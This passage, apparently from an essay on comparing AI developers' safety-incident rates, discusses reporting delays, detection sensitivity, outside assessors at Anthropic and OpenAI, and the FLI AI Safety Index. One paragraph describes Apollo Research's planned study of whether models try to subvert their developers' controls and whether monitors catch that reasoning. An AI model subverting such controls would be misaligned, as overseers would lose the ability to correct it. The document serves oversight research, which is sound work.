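| October | 30 | 75% | 40 |
| November | 20 | 50% | 40 |

In the raw figures, incidents appear to fall by 44% in two months, but the corrected figures show no change. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the last six months of their self-driving data for the same reason.

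This correction assumes that reporting delays are stable. If better monitoring in November raised the share of incidents found in the first month from 50% to 80%, the developer would report 32 incidents and the formula would convert these to 64, falsely indicating a surge. Estimates of the usual delay may also be too short, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet.

The corrected figure of 40 also includes only the incidents that the developer's existing monitoring will eventually find. If that is 60% of all incidents, the true number is about 67 a month.

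### Outcomes that are noticed whoever is looking

These corrections are less necessary for events that become known even if a developer monitors very little. Airbag deployments are one such event for self-driving cars. For AI developers, candidates include deaths, prolonged outages of public services and paid insurance claims. Intrusions are a weaker candidate because the victims may not notice them, as Anthropic's cases showed.

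But serious incidents are rare, and a small count can't distinguish developers whose safety is similar. If A and B each had 20 serious incidents in a year, A's true rate could be anywhere from about half of B's to about twice as high. If A had 20, B would need 8 or fewer for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Reliably detecting a 20% difference would take about 350 serious events at one developer and 280 at the other. Developer A would need more than 17 times its current use to have that many. Combining several years of data would help, but developers replace their models every few months, so the result would mostly describe systems that are no longer in use. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because one fault can cause many incidents.

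Counting less severe outcomes gives more incidents to compare, but the counts then depend more on how closely each developer monitors its systems. The best choice is probably the mildest outcome that outsiders would still notice most of the time.

### When nobody knows the sensitivity

Most developers have not published their detection sensitivity. Readers can still ask how unequal detection would have to be to explain a gap:

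true ratio = reported ratio ÷ (A's sensitivity ÷ B's sensitivity)

A reports six times as many minor failures as B, which is compatible with several conclusions:

| How much likelier A is to detect a failure | A's true rate compared with B's |
| --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 6 times as high |
| 2 times | 3 times as high |
| 3 times | 2 times as high |
| 6 times | The same |
| 12 times | Half as high |

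Woods and colleagues applied the same reasoning to errors in British cancer registries. The calculation is useful only if someone can judge which row is plausible. If A monitored all its traffic and B monitored a random fifth with an equally good monitor, A would be five times as likely to detect a given failure. A's true rate would then be 1.2 times B's, and monitoring would explain most of the gap.

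A range for each developer often shows the uncertainty better than a single ratio. If A's sensitivity is between 50% and 70%, it had between 840 and 1,176 minor failures. If B's is between 5% and 30%, it had between 327 and 1,960, and the two can't be ranked because the ranges overlap. But if B could show that it detects at least 20% of its minor failures, it would have had at most 490, and A would have the worse record. B would then benefit from publishing its sensitivity, even though it detects a much smaller share of its failures than A does.

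### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most direct way to get these numbers is for one assessor to measure them at several companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting outside assessors in late 2026, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". The company is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

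These redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), had weaker formal protection, since Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal version of the report, whereas the November team had much deeper access and so saw more material that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. An assessor's formal right to publish is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence readers will see.

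OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. In September the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

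The critics are right that the programme falls short of what was promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* itself says that Transluce's staff will not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. They will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, starting in early December. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge how thorough the review was.

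Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an OpenAI oversight committee will receive the full findings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught failures like the attack on Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. A public comparison limited to released models would leave out some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

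Apollo's own project comes closer to measuring sensitivity. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

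These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the account METR published.

None of this work yet makes the two companies comparable. METR is the only assessor both have named. At Anthropic it has so far examined research acceleration and a risk report, while its first assignment at OpenAI is to examine misbehaviour in one training run. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a more basic obstacle is that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify. A common assessor would help most if it started with a narrow claim, such as what share of the same 200 planted failures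 each company finds.

### Process measures and the AI Safety Index

Assessors can also compare what developers do to prevent failures and find them. Measures of this work, unlike incident counts, improve when a developer looks harder for failures. Apollo gives the example of whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Other examples are how long a company keeps its logs and how quickly a person reviews an alarm.

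High coverage doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. A company that monitors all its traffic but recognises 10% of failures finds the same share of them as one that monitors a fifth of its traffic and recognises half of the failures there. Process measures can also stop being useful for telling good performers from bad ones, as happened when hospitals' compliance with clot prevention approached 100%.

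The broadest published comparison of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), by a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. The table gives the overall result and two of the six areas:

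| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− |

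No company ranks above another that has a better grade for information sharing. Meta, however, ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud despite doing worse on current harms. Information sharing counts directly for only a sixth of the overall score, so raising that grade from D− to B+ would add just 0.43 points. But the experts relied mainly on public documents in the other areas too. Companies that publish more may be safer, or they may simply give graders more to reward. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor safety practice.

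Companies score higher on the index for being open, which helps offset incident counts that make open companies look worse. But disclosing an incident could lower one grade and raise another, because one indicator covers a company's publicly reported safety incidents and its response to them, while another covers its record of reporting serious incidents to governments and others. The net effect depends on the weights each expert chooses. The summer edition used evidence only up to 3 June, before the year's best-known intrusions became public, so the next edition will be a better test of how the index treats incidents.

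The index is a reasonable guide to which companies have stated policies and outside testing. Its grades can't correct incident counts, because a B− doesn't indicate what share of its own failures a company finds.

### Not penalising developers that look hard

Ranking developers by corrected rates removes most of the penalty for looking hard for incidents, but only if developers gain nothing by leaving their sensitivity unmeasured. A regulator or insurer could assign a low default sensitivity to those that don't measure it. With a default of 5%, B's 98 minor failures would become an estimated 1,960, twice A's estimate. B could halve its figure by showing that it finds 10% of its minor failures. For a developer that reports no incidents, the default would give an upper limit of 60 instead of zero.

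Any default is somewhat arbitrary, and this one would be hard on small companies that can't afford the measurement. It still seems better than the usual practice of comparing reported counts without adjustment, which in effect assumes that every developer finds all of its safety problems.

Recording who first found each serious incident would also help. A developer that discovers and discloses its own failures is behaving better than one whose failures a journalist exposes. This measure is biased toward little-known companies, because fewer outsiders look for their failures and they can more easily appear to have found them all themselves.

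Searching old records raises a developer's average time to detection. If developers reported the incidents found this way separately from those found by routine monitoring, a thorough search would not look like a decline in performance.

### What a comparable safety report should disclose

- The definition of an incident, with separate counts for actual harms, near misses and blocked attempts
- Exposure for each type of use, in units such as conversations or hours of agent work
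- The share of use that the developer monitored, and how long it keeps its logs
- Detection sensitivity for each level of severity, with an interval and an account of who wrote the test cases
- The share of alarms that reviewers confirmed, and the share of confirmed incidents that the developer published
- Counts of both faults and the failures they caused
- The estimated start, detection, repair and disclosure dates of each serious incident, and who found it
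- Any change in monitoring or definitions since the last report, with the old and new methods applied to the same month
- What outside assessors asked to see, what the developer refused, and what it redacted
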